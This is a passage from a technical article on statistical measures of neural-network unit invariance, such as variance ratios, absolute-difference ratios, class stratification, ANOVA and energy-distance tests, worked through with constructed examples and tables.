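|---|---|
| Uniform (flat between two limits) | 0.87 |
| Bell curve | 0.89 |
| Laplace (a sharper peak and heavier tails) | 0.94 |
| Exponential | 1.00 |
| 10 for half the images, 0 for the rest | 1.00 |
| 10 for 1% of the images, 0 for the rest | 5.03 |

We can use these ratios to work out how much the choice between NV and ND can matter. Suppose that all the rows of the matrix share one distribution, all the columns share another, and both are long enough for self-pairs to be negligible. ND is then the square root of NV, multiplied by the ratio for the columns and divided by the ratio for the rows. If rotation produces a bell curve and the columns have two equally tall, narrow peaks, ND is about 13% higher than the square root of NV. If the unit instead fires for only 1% of images, ND is more than five times the square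 root of NV.

The lower limit of 0.87 is a form of Glasser's inequality, which says that the standard deviation is at least $\sqrt{3}$ times the Gini deviation (half the Gini mean difference). *The Distance Standard Deviation* (Edelmann, Richards and Vogel, 2017) gives a short proof. The Gini mean difference is four times the covariance between a value and its rank, expressed as a fraction from 0 to 1. These ranks are spread evenly, so their standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{12}$. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the Gini mean difference is at most $4/\sqrt{12} \approx 1.15$ times the standard deviation.

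Luo and colleagues print the inequality with the variance on the left, where the standard deviation should be. Their version can't hold in general, because dividing all the values by 100 divides the variance by 10,000 but the Gini deviation by only 100. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 0.083, while $\sqrt{3}$ times the Gini deviation is 0.289. Han, Wang and Wu (2025) state the inequality correctly in *Higher-order Gini indices*.

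#### Heavy tails and precision

The Gini mean difference is less sensitive than the variance to extreme values. If one value in a thousand from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 is replaced with 10, the variance rises by about 10%, the standard deviation by about 5% and the Gini mean difference by only 1.6%. Gerstenberger and Vogel show that an outlier's effect on the standard deviation grows with the square of its distance from the centre, but only in proportion to that distance for the Gini mean difference.

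This robustness is modest. An arbitrarily small share of bad values can still make the Gini mean difference as large as one likes if they are extreme enough, and Gerstenberger and Vogel don't call it robust in the modern sense. But it is finite whenever the mean is, while some heavy-tailed distributions have a finite mean and an infinite variance. Any dataset from such a distribution has a finite variance, but that variance tends to keep growing as data are added.

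Gerstenberger and Vogel also compared how precisely the standard deviation and the Gini mean difference can be estimated from a sample. The *relative efficiency* is the number of samples needed for the standard deviation divided by the number needed for the Gini mean difference to reach the same relative precision, when samples are large. A ratio above 1 means the Gini mean difference is more precise for the same sample size.

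| Distribution | Relative efficiency of the Gini mean difference |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.98 |
| Uniform | 1.00 |
| Laplace | 1.21 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom (slightly heavy tails) | 1.14 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom (heavier tails) | 2.15 |
| Bell curve with 0.8% of values from one three times as wide | 1.40 |

For an exact bell curve, the Gini mean difference requires about 2% more samples. This disadvantage disappears if just 0.031% of the values, about 3 in 10,000, come from a bell curve three times as wide. Its advantage on heavier-tailed data is smaller when there are few values. In simulations with the t distribution, its relative efficiency was 1.19 for samples of 10 values and 1.50 for samples of 50.

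Efficiency is probably a minor consideration when measuring invariance. SD is usually computed from thousands of images, and TD averages over thousands of rows, even though each row may have only 25 values. The 25 rotations are also a fixed list that the researcher chose, not a random sample from a wider population. The lower sensitivity to large gaps matters more because it changes what ND measures, however much data there is.

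#### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Luo and colleagues provide some practical evidence on the choice between absolute and squared differences. They trained reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect rewards, and penalised variability in total reward to discourage risky choices. They compared nine measures of variability and noted that the Gini deviation and the variance differ only in the distance function.

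In a simple maze, the agent could take a short path through a square with a random reward or a longer, safer path. Penalising the variance made training unstable, and it was hard to find settings that worked. Penalising the Gini deviation led the agent to the safer path for all four reward distributions tested. The standard deviation worked well when the rewards roughly followed a bell curve, but less well when they were uniform or heavy-tailed. In a simulated moon landing with a random reward on one side, agents trained with the Gini deviation chose the other side more than 80% of the time.

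This supports the absolute difference, but it is weak evidence about invariance measures. Luo and colleagues attribute the instability to the squared reward in the training signal, which makes the signal sensitive to the scale of the rewards. They couldn't solve this by rescaling the rewards, because that changes the balance between the average reward and the penalty. NV divides one variance by another, so the scale cancels, and nobody uses it to train a network.

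#### The distance standard deviation

Another measure built from pairwise distances is the *distance standard deviation*, which Edelmann and colleagues studied. Its square combines three averages over independent draws $X$, $X'$ and $X''$:

$$E|X - X'|^2 + \left(E|X - X'|\right)^2 - 2E\left(|X - X'|\,|X - X''|\right).$$

The distance standard deviation is never larger than the standard deviation or the Gini mean difference. It works well for heavy-tailed distributions. For the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, it reaches 99% of the best possible efficiency, compared with 86% for the Gini mean difference and 40% for the standard deviation. For the normal distribution, it reaches only 78%.

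The distance standard deviation can also fall when we add independent noise, which makes it a poor choice for measuring invariance. Suppose a unit outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we add independent noise spread evenly between 0 and 1. The resulting values are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The variance and the Gini mean difference both rise, as expected, but Edelmann and colleagues show that the distance standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.42. A unit that switches between two values could therefore appear more invariant after we add noise.

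### Pairs within and between classes

The values in a column come from different classes of image, such as cats and cars, and it is useful to know how much of SD comes from differences between the classes. Let $p_c$ be the share of images in class $c$, and let $D_{ce}$ be the mean distance between a random activation from class $c$ and one from class $e$. The mean over all pairs in a column is then

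$$D = \sum_c p_c^2\, D_{cc} + \sum_{c \neq e} p_c\, p_e\, D_{ce}.$$

The first sum comes from pairs of images in the same class and the second from pairs in different classes. With ten equally common classes, 90% of pairs are in different classes, so SD mainly reflects the distances between images in different classes.

For squared distance, this leads to a familiar result. Let $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ be the mean and variance of the activations in class $c$. Two random activations from the same class have an expected squared difference of $2\sigma_c^2$. For two from different classes, it is $\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2 + (\mu_c - \mu_e)^2$, because the variances add up and the class means may also differ. Substituting these into the formula and collecting terms gives

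$$D = 2\left[\sum_c p_c\,\sigma_c^2 + \sum_c p_c\,(\mu_c - \mu)^2\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean. The expression in brackets is the *law of total variance*: the total variance is the average variance within the classes plus the variance of the class means.

The pairs that cross classes contribute to both parts, since two images of different classes also differ for the same reasons as two images of one class. To isolate what the classes add, we have to subtract this ordinary variation. This works for any distance function:

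$$D = \sum_c p_c\, D_{cc} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c,\,e} p_c\, p_e\left(2D_{ce} - D_{cc} - D_{ee}\right).$$

The first part is the average spread within a class, which is the only spread that a stratified measure normalizes by. The second is the extra spread between classes, and for $d = |x - y|^a$ the expression in parentheses is the energy distance between two classes. *Distance-based analysis of variance* (2012) generalises the split used in traditional analysis of variance in this way, replacing the squared distance with any distance. *DISCO analysis* (2010) uses powers of $|x - y|$ and shows that $a = 2$ gives exactly the traditional split.

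With squared distance, the part between classes depends only on the class means. Suppose a unit outputs −1 or 1 with equal probability for cats, and always 0 for cars. Both classes have a mean of 0, so the part between classes is zero, even though we can tell with certainty from the unit's output which class an image belongs to. With the absolute difference, the average distance is 1 between a cat and a car, 1 between two cats, and 0 between two cars. The expression in parentheses is $2 - 1 - 0 = 1$, so the absolute difference detects the difference between the classes. The same example shows why the family stops at $a = 2$. With $a = 4$, the expression is $2 - 8 - 0 = -6$, but the spread between classes can't be negative.

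The power also affects how much of SD comes from differences between classes. The nearly invariant cat detector from the section on batches had an SD of about 1.96, of which 1.76, or 90%, came from the difference between cats and everything else. If its small variations follow a bell curve, squaring the distances raises that share to more than 99%. NV therefore measures this unit's changes under rotation almost entirely relative to the gap between its two peaks.

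### What activation functions do to the measures

A layer often ends with an *activation function*, such as ReLU, which is a fixed function applied to each value separately. ELU, a smoother alternative, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces a negative number $x$ with $\alpha(e^x - 1)$, which levels off at $-\alpha$. Quiroga and colleagues argue in an appendix that such functions never increase the variance of their inputs.

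The easiest way to prove this is to look at pairs. The slope of ReLU is either 0 or 1. The slope of ELU is 1 for positive numbers and $\alpha e^x$ for negative ones, so it never exceeds 1 if $\alpha$ is at most 1. A function whose slope always lies between 0 and 1 can't move two values further apart, so

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le |x - y|.$$

If $d$ depends only on the gap between two values and never decreases as the gap grows, then no pair's distance rises. TD and SD are averages of these distances, so they can't rise either. The proof covers every power of the gap and saturating distances, which stop growing beyond a set gap. It also covers variance, because variance is half the mean squared difference.

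Quiroga and colleagues' proof has a gap, although their conclusion for these functions is correct. They write the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. They then argue that the activation function can only lower the mean of the squares and raise the mean, so the variance can't rise. But raising a negative mean towards zero makes its square smaller, which on its own would increase the variance. For the values −11 and −9, ReLU raises the mean from −10 to 0, and the square of the mean falls from 100 to 0.

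Their condition on the function is also too weak. They require only that it never lowers a negative number, which allows a function that turns $x$ into $-10x$ for negative $x$ and leaves 0 unchanged. This function sends −1 to 10, so it increases the distance between −1 and 0 from 1 to 10.

The result doesn't extend to every common activation function. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) lists the *Lipschitz constants* of several, which are the largest factors by which they can stretch the distance between two inputs. The constant is 1 for ReLU, 1 for ELU if $\alpha$ is at most 1, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth function that many language models use. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the constant for GELU and shows that the function is steepest at an input of $\sqrt{2}$. GELU can increase the distances between values near that point by up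 to 13%, and their variance by up to 27%. The effect is small for widely spread values, because the slope of GELU is close to 1 for large inputs and close to 0 for very negative ones.

Even for ReLU, the result applies only to TD and SD separately. Their ratio can still rise if ReLU shrinks SD by a larger factor than TD. The following table shows two invented units, each with two images and two rotations, before and after ReLU. The variances are population variances, and ND uses the absolute difference.

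| | Image 1 | Image 2 | TV | SV | NV | ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit C, before ReLU | −11, −9 | 0, 2 | 1 | 30.25 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Unit C, after ReLU | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit D, before ReLU | −10, 0 | 10, 10 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Unit D, after ReLU | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Before ReLU, Unit C has very different values for the two images and changes little under rotation. ReLU removes most of the difference between the images, because that difference lies below zero, but keeps the change from 0 to 2 under rotation. NV therefore rises from 0.03 to 1, even though the unit's values change less under rotation than before. By contrast, ReLU makes Unit D exactly invariant, because its only change under rotation lies below zero.

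A rise in NV or ND after an activation function therefore doesn't indicate an error in the measure. Quiroga and colleagues question Goodfellow's measure using their result about variance and the differences in the measure's scores between convolutional layers and the activation functions that follow them. But Goodfellow's measure is also a ratio, so we can't infer from a result about variance alone whether it should rise or fall.

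## Constructed examples with several modes

We can test how well each distance function handles several peaks by inventing units whose behaviour we know exactly and calculating their scores. Peaks down the columns of the sample-transformation matrix affect the denominator of ND, while peaks along the rows affect the numerator, so each case needs its own example.

### Two peaks down a column

Suppose half the images in a dataset show cars and half show cats. A unit outputs an average of 0 for cars and 10 for cats, and every entry in its matrix includes independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Rotating a picture of a cat therefore changes the unit's value as much, on average, as replacing it with a picture of another cat. Assume there are enough images and rotations for self-pairs to be negligible.

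The variance along each row is 1, so TV is 1. Down a column, the noise contributes 1 and the class means, each 5 away from the overall mean, contribute 25, so SV is 26. NV is 1/26, or about 0.04, and its square root is about 0.20.

For the absolute difference, we need the average gap between two draws from a bell curve, which Gerstenberger and Vogel give as $2/\sqrt{\pi}$ times the standard deviation. TD is therefore about 1.13. Half the pairs in a column come from the same class and also differ by 1.13 on average, while the other half differ by about 10:

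$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1.13 + 10}{2} \approx 5.56, \qquad \mathrm{ND} = \frac{1.13}{5.56} \approx 0.20.$$

ND is therefore almost equal to the square root of NV, and both make the unit look close to invariant. Quiroga and colleagues proposed distances for this kind of unit, but using the absolute difference barely changes its score. The gap between cats and cars inflates the denominator under either measure. Pairs of one cat and one car contribute 5 of the 5.56 in SD, and they would contribute just as much if rotation had no effect on the unit.

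A saturating distance reduces the effect of the gap between the classes. If $d$ is the smaller of $|x-y|$ and 2, every pair of a cat and a car counts as 2 instead of 10. The cap also affects the 16% of same-class pairs that differ by more than 2, which lowers the average over all same-class pairs from 1.13 to 1.03. SD is then $(1.03 + 2)/2 \approx 1.51$ and ND is about 0.68. The stratified measure removes the effect of the gap because rows and columns have the same distribution within each class, so the ratio is 1 for any choice of $d$.

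The scores also depend on how common cats are, even though the unit's behaviour stays the same:

| Measure | 50% cats | 10% cats | 1% cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| NV | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Square root of NV | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| ND, absolute difference | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| ND, absolute difference capped at 2 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Stratified NV or ND | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The absolute difference does help when one peak is much smaller than the other, because it gives a few large gaps less weight than the squared difference does. The middle column shows a unit that picks out one of ten equally common classes. Its ND of 0.41 is closer to 1 than the square root of its NV is, but still well below 1.

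#### The same problem in medical measurement

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they ask how reliable a measurement is. They often use the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between patients rather than measurement error. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* notes that a given amount of error looks more important in a homogeneous group than in a varied one. According to *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain*, choosing participants who differ more in age can raise the intraclass correlation. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* found a strong positive correlation between this coefficient and the variance between people in simulated datasets.

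If we treat the rotations of an image as repeated measurements of it, and rotation doesn't shift the average, the intraclass correlation is 1 − NV. For the unit above, it is 0.96 over all images, which is excellent by the brain-scan study's standards. Among cats alone it is 0, which is as poor as it can be, even though the "measurement error" is the same.

### When the gap between classes belongs in the denominator

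A score of 0.04 can be right. Suppose the next layer uses the unit only to detect whether the image shows a cat, by checking whether its value is above 5. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes a value across that threshold about 3 times in 10 million. For this purpose the unit is almost invariant, and it makes sense to compare the effect of rotation with the gap between the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise wanted a denominator that rewards selectivity, so that a unit couldn't score well if it was "simply always active".

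The gap between cats and cars doesn't belong in the denominator if the network has to tell cats apart. Rotation changes the example unit's value as much as a change of cat does, so the value carries no lasting information about which cat is in the picture. A stratified score of 1 is therefore correct. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) gives an example where finer distinctions matter. A network trained to ignore colour becomes worse at recognising cat breeds by coat colour. A measure dominated by the gap between cats and cars would barely reflect this loss.

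The choice also depends on what varies within a class. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, measured the invariance of whole layers with a ratio much like ND. They divided the average distance between two images that differ only in their transformation by the average distance between any two images in the dataset. They typically used 30 classes, so about 97% of the pairs in the denominator came from different classes.

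Stratifying would have made little sense here. Speicher and colleagues built each class from a single photograph of an object, which they transformed and pasted onto different backgrounds. Two images of the same object in the same position differ only in their background. A stratified measure would therefore compare the effect of a transformation with that of changing the background, and a network that had learned to ignore backgrounds would score very poorly.

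When both questions matter, we can report both scores. For the example unit, a reader would learn from an NV of 0.04 over all images and 1 within classes that rotation doesn't interfere with distinguishing cats from cars, but obscures the other differences between images.

### Two peaks along a row

The second example concerns the numerator. Two units each output about 0 for half the images and about 10 for the other half. We test them on upright and upside-down versions of every image.

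- The *drifting* unit is 1 below its centre when the image is upright and 1 above it when the image is upside down. Its rows are (−1, 1) or (9, 11).
- The *flipping* unit doesn't change at all for 96% of images. For the other 4%, it switches from 0 to 10 or from 10 to 0, equally often in each direction.

Each row has two values, so $D$, as Quiroga and colleagues define it, averages over four pairs, including two self-pairs. A row of the drifting unit therefore has a mean squared distance of $(4+4)/4 = 2$ and a mean absolute distance of $(2+2)/4 = 1$. When the other unit flips in a row, that row has a mean squared distance of 50 and a mean absolute distance of 5. Only 4% of its rows flip, so its TD is $0.04 \times 50 = 2$ for squared distance and $0.04 \times 5 = 0.2$ for absolute distance.

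Both units have the same SD because each column contains two equally common values that are 10 apart. Any difference between their scores therefore comes from TD.

| Distance | TD, drifting | TD, flipping | SD, both units | ND, drifting | ND, flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 2 | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Absolute difference | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Absolute difference capped at 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
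| 1 if the gap exceeds 5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |

Leaving out the self-pairs would double every TD and ND in the table without changing the order of the units.

Squared distance gives a tie, absolute distance makes the drifting unit look five times less invariant, and the on-off distance in the last row reverses the order. The flipping unit's ND is 0.04 throughout, since it outputs only two different values. The distances differ in how much a drift of 2 counts compared with the gap of 10 between the peaks. Under the cap, the drift counts as much as the gap, so the drifting unit scores 1 even though its two peaks are easy to tell apart.

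I chose the numbers so that the two units tie under squared distance. The flipping unit's jumps are 5 times as large as the drifting unit's, but happen for one image in 25. For the distance $|x-y|^a$, the drifting unit has the larger TD when $5^a < 25$, which is when $a < 2$.

Each distance reflects a judgement about whether many small changes or a few large ones are worse, so no calculation can settle which order is correct. If the next layer depends only on whether the value is above 5, the drift is harmless and each flip could cause a mistake, so the on-off distance is suitable. If the unit instead estimates a quantity, such as the width of an object, a constant drift could matter more than a rare failure, and the absolute difference would be more suitable. Squared distance suits a user for whom one error of 10 is as bad as 25 errors of 2.

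With class labels, we can count harmful changes without choosing a cut-off. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) measures how often a transformed image is closest, in the network's internal space, to an untransformed image of a different class. If we apply this measure to each unit separately, with upright images as the untransformed ones and the two peaks as the classes, the drifting unit scores 0% because its value of 1 for an upside-down image is 2 away from the nearest upright image of the same class and 8 away from the nearest one of the other class. The flipping unit scores 4%.

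The paper uses this check because perfect invariance isn't always desirable. If a transformation can turn an image of one class into an image of another, as when a handwritten 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9, an exactly invariant network must represent both the same way. ND can still be low in this case if enough other images remain far apart, so a low ND isn't enough to tell this loss of information from useful invariance.

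### Stratifying or capping

Stratifying by class gives a clear answer in the first example, but it requires labels that match the peaks. If a unit outputs 10 for tabby cats and 0 for all other cats, the class "cat" contains both peaks. The gap between them inflates the denominator within that class, as the gap between cats and cars did in the whole dataset. The same happens if a unit responds to something unrelated to the labels, such as a dark background.

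A stratified score discards the gap between classes even when it is useful. If the noise in the first example shrinks from 1 to 0.01, the unit separates cats from cars almost perfectly and NV falls to 0.000004, but the stratified score is still 1. A unit that does little except identify the class can get a bad score because its values hardly vary within a class.

Stratifying can raise the score sharply even when a transformation affects every class in the same way. In the first example, the score rises from 0.04 to 1 because cats and cars have different means, although rotation affects both classes identically. In their earlier paper, Quiroga and colleagues took higher stratified scores on real networks as evidence that the networks learn a different invariance for each class, but different class means could also produce higher scores.

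Some of the trouble comes from how the stratified measure averages over classes. A cat detector that ends in a ReLU might output exactly 0 for every image in nine classes out of ten. If its NV among cats is 0.1 and the rule for dead units assigns 1 to each of the other classes, the average is 0.91. It would be better to average TV and SV over the classes before dividing, as Quiroga and colleagues do for the positions in a feature map. This gives 0.1, because the nine classes with zero output add nothing to either average.

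A cap needs no labels, so it also works on peaks that don't correspond to any labelled class, but choosing the cap is difficult. The next table compares the original cat-and-car unit with a steadier one. The steadier unit has the same class means and spread within each class, but rotation changes its values by a standard deviation of only 0.1.

| Distance | ND, original unit | ND, steadier unit |
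|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Capped at 5 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Capped at 2 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Capped at 1 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Capped at 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Absolute difference, stratified | 1 | 0.10 |

Caps of 1 and 2 come reasonably close to the stratified scores. A cap of 5 leaves much of the inflation. With a cap of 0.1, almost any change counts as large, and the steadier unit looks nearly as bad as noise. A good cap is therefore close to the typical spread within a class, which is hard to know without labels. It also has to suit the scale of each unit. As the drifting and flipping units showed, a cap that shrinks the gap between classes also shrinks any equally large jump that rotation causes.

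The choice of threshold also matters a lot in Goodfellow and colleagues' measure. They set the threshold so that 1% of random inputs exceed it. For the original cat-and-car unit, this threshold is about 12.05, which is inside the upper peak. About 2% of rotated cats exceed it, compared with 1% of all images, so the score is about 2, where noise would score 1 and a perfectly invariant unit 100. If the threshold is instead 5, which is between the peaks, practically every rotated cat and half of all images exceed it. The score is again 2, but this is now the highest score possible, because half of all images exceed the threshold.

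Jang and colleagues measure each unit only on images that activate it above a threshold, which they chose by experiment. For each image, they switched off all units below a candidate threshold and checked the network's accuracy. They kept the highest threshold that reduced accuracy by about 1%. This was 10% of a unit's maximum response in a network trained on faces and 5% in one trained on a large set of everyday images.

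This doesn't need labels, but their score compares the change under a transformation with the size of the response, not with the variation between images. Among cats, the original unit changes by about 1.13 on average, and the two responses add up to about 20, so its score is $1 - 1.13/20 \approx 0.94$ out of 1. Even with the cars left out, the unit looks almost invariant because its response to cats is far from zero.

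## Tests that compare distributions across transformations

NV and ND compare the spread along the rows of the sample-transformation matrix with the spread down its columns. We can also compare the columns with each other, since an invariant unit has identical columns.

### Comparing the column means

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) is a standard test of whether several groups have the same mean. Quiroga and colleagues apply the simplest version, *one-way ANOVA*, to each unit's matrix and treat each transformation as a group. The null hypothesis is that all the column means are equal. Their *ANOVA measure* is 1 if the test rejects this hypothesis, meaning the unit is not invariant, and 0 otherwise.

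The test compares the variance of the column means with the variance within the columns. For $n$ images,

$$F = \frac{n \times \mathrm{Var}(\text{column means})}{\mathrm{SV}}.$$

In the table of three images and three rotations, the column means are 6, 7 and 8, with a variance of 1, and SV is 16.67, so $F$ is $3/16.67 = 0.18$, which is no evidence of a difference. With 10,000 images and the same column means and SV, $F$ would be 600, which is overwhelming evidence. The effect of rotation is the same size in both cases, but with 10,000 images we can be much more certain that it exists.

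A network has many units, so some will fail the test by chance. At a significance level of 1%, we would expect about 10,000 false rejections among a million units with equal column means. Quiroga and colleagues use a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For a million units, the level falls from 1% to 1 in 100 million.

With 25 rotations and 10,000 images, the correction raises the $F$ needed for rejection only from about 1.8 to 3.5. If rotation shifts a unit's value by the same amount for every image, $F$ is NV times the number of images $n$, so the test rejects a unit with an NV of 0.0004. With a threshold this low, it is not surprising that the measure rejected almost every unit in real networks.

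One-way ANOVA also assumes that the groups are independent, but every column contains the same images. *Repeated-measures ANOVA* handles this by removing each image's average before estimating the noise. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* recommends it for experiments that observe the same subjects under several conditions. Strale (2024), in *Partitioning for Enhanced Statistical Power and Noise Reduction*, ran both tests on the same simulated numbers and got an $F$ of 4.28 from the one-way test and 12.31 from the repeated-measures test. For our table, $F$ rises from 0.18 to 3. The repeated-measures test is usually more sensitive, so it would probably reject even more units.

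Quiroga and colleagues describe the null hypothesis as equivalent to invariance. Invariance does make the column means equal, but a unit with equal column means can still respond to the transformation.

### Energy distance

Suppose a unit outputs 5, 5, 5, 5 for four upright images and 0, 10, 0, 10 for the same images upside down. Both sets of outputs have a mean of 5, so $F$ is 0, even though the transformation changes every value.

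*Energy distance* can detect this difference. Let $X$ and $X'$ be independent random draws from one column, and $Y$ and $Y'$ independent draws from the other. For an exponent $a$, the energy distance is

$$\mathcal{E}_a = 2E|X-Y|^a - E|X-X'|^a - E|Y-Y'|^a.$$

We used this same expression to measure the extra spread between two classes, and here we apply it to two transformations. It is positive when values from different columns are further apart than we would expect from the spread within each column.

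In the example, every value in the first column is 5 away from every value in the second. The values in the first column are all the same. Two random draws from the second column differ by 10 half the time.

| Exponent | $2E\lvert X-Y\rvert^a$ | $E\lvert X-X'\rvert^a$ | $E\lvert Y-Y'\rvert^a$ | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$ | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $a = 2$ | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Rizzo and Székely state the general result in *DISCO analysis*. If $a$ is strictly between 0 and 2 and the averages are finite, the energy distance is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If $a = 2$, it is twice the squared difference between the means, so it is zero whenever the means are equal.

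For $a = 1$, we can see why from an identity in *Neural Generative Distributional Regression* (2026). Let $F(t)$ and $G(t)$ be the shares of values at or below $t$ in the two columns. Then

$$\mathcal{E}_1 = 2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(t) - G(t)\right)^2 dt.$$

The integrand is never negative, so differences at one threshold can't cancel differences at another. In the example, the shares differ by 0.5 at every threshold between 0 and 10, which gives $2 \times 10 \times 0.25 = 5$.

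Rizzo and Székely give a short proof for single numbers that uses a similar integral for every exponent $a$ below 2, but their formula is correct only for $a = 1$. If one column contains only 1s and the other only 2s, the energy distance at $a = 1.5$ is 2, while their integral gives 3.66. The theorem still holds, and they cite a separate proof that also covers vectors.

The exponent can't be 0 either, because the energy distance is then always zero, as *From Kinetic Theory to AI* (2025) notes. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) points out that neuroscientists often average responses over repeated trials and compare only the averages, which corresponds to $a = 2$.

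The theorem shows an advantage of non-squared distances, but only for comparing columns. It doesn't show that ND detects changes that NV misses. TV is computed along the rows and is 12.5 for this unit, so NV is 0.75 even though ANOVA finds no difference.

### Splitting the total distance

With more than two transformations, we can combine the energy distances between all pairs of columns. *DISCO*, short for "distance components", does this with the same split that we applied to classes earlier. With the $m$ columns of a matrix as the groups and $d = |x-y|^a$, the split is

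$$D(\text{all entries}) = \mathrm{SD} + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j<k}\mathcal{E}_a(\text{column } j, \text{column } k).$$

*DISCO analysis* multiplies every term by half the number of entries, which doesn't affect the split. The within-group part is SD, the denominator of ND. For the unit above, $a = 1$ gives $3.75 = 2.5 + 1.25$, so a third of the total comes from differences between the columns. With $a = 2$, the split is $25 = 25 + 0$.

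To test whether the columns differ, let $S$ be the between-group part, $W$ the within-group part and $N$ the number of entries. The test statistic is

$$F_a = \frac{S/(m-1)}{W/(N-m)}.$$

This is the ordinary ANOVA $F$ when $a = 2$. For smaller exponents, the test can detect any difference between distributions with finite variances, given enough data.

Rizzo and Székely illustrate this with 81 measurements of gravity from eight series of experiments in the 1930s. They subtracted each series' mean, so ANOVA could no longer detect any difference. DISCO with $a = 1$ still detected one ($p = 0.046$), and plots show that some series varied more than others.

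They consider $a = 1$ the most natural choice and suggest smaller exponents for heavy-tailed data. *Hypothesis Testing Using Pairwise Distances and Associated Kernels* (Sejdinovic, Gretton and colleagues, 2012) shows that energy distance is equivalent to a kernel-based distance that machine-learning researchers use to compare distributions. It also shows that exponents other than 1 can give more powerful tests.

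#### Shuffling within rows

DISCO uses a *permutation test* to decide whether $F_a$ is larger than chance would explain. The test repeatedly shuffles the values among the groups and recalculates $F_a$. The $p$-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, for which $F_a$ is at least as large as the original value.

Each row comes from a single image, and shuffling the whole matrix would ignore this. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) warns against rearrangements that destroy known dependence in the data. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes one solution, which is to shuffle only within blocks of related observations. Here the blocks are the rows.

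For the unit above, there are 16 ways to swap or keep the two values in each of the four rows. Four of them give an $F_1$ as large as the original, so $p = 0.25$. With 20 images in the same proportions, only four of about a million arrangements do. Shuffling within rows is still only approximate if some transformations are more alike than others. For example, a unit's values are usually more similar at 0 and 10 degrees than at 0 and 180 degrees.

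The permutation test is hard to combine with a Bonferroni correction. *DISCO analysis* cites advice that 99 to 999 random shuffles are enough, but with 999 shuffles the smallest possible $p$-value is 0.001. Reaching a threshold of 1 in 100 million would take about 100 million shuffles per unit.

Testing a whole layer as one vector would avoid the correction, but it can miss differences. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) shows that when vectors have very many coordinates, energy distance based on ordinary Euclidean distance can detect only differences in the means and in the total variance. The test could therefore miss a change in the shape of each unit's distribution.

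### The same distribution but different values

No comparison of columns can tell us whether each image keeps its own value. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for one upright image and 10 for another, and the two values swap when we turn the images upside down:

| | Upright | Upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Image 2 | 10 | 0 |

Both columns contain one 0 and one 10, so the energy distance is zero for every exponent, even though each image's value changes between columns. With the absolute difference, TD and SD are both 5, so ND is 1. ND is also 1 for any other distance function that gives a nonzero distance here, because the rows contain the same values as the columns.

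The next table compares this kind of unit with three others, using four images and two transformations.

| Unit | First column | Second column | Difference in means | Energy distance ($a = 1$) | TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifting | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 5, 15, 5, 15 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Spreading | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Swapping | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

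The swapping unit changes the most, but the column comparisons can't distinguish it from the invariant one. ANOVA can detect only the shifting unit. Energy distance also detects the spreading unit, and TD detects all three units that change.

#### Three hypotheses about a treatment

Researchers who study treatment effects make the same distinctions. In *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects*, Athey, Nareklishvili and Spiess (2026) compare three versions of the hypothesis that a treatment does nothing. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, each with the matching measure of invariance.

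| Hypothesis | Measure for a network |
|---|---|
| The average effect is zero | ANOVA |
| The distribution of outcomes is the same with and without treatment | Energy distance or DISCO, with $a$ below 2 |
| The treatment has no effect on any individual | TD, or equally TV |

In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so researchers can't observe both outcomes for the same person. They have to test the strongest hypothesis, that the drug has no effect on anyone, indirectly. That hypothesis implies that the average effect is zero, but *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) shows that an experiment can reject a zero average effect without rejecting the stronger hypothesis.

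This problem doesn't arise for a network, because we can run it on the same image under every transformation and compare the values directly.

#### What equal columns imply

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give an example with the same structure as the swapping unit. The outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the treatment, but changing the treatment always flips it. They prove that statistical independence between treatment and outcome puts no limit on how often individual outcomes change.

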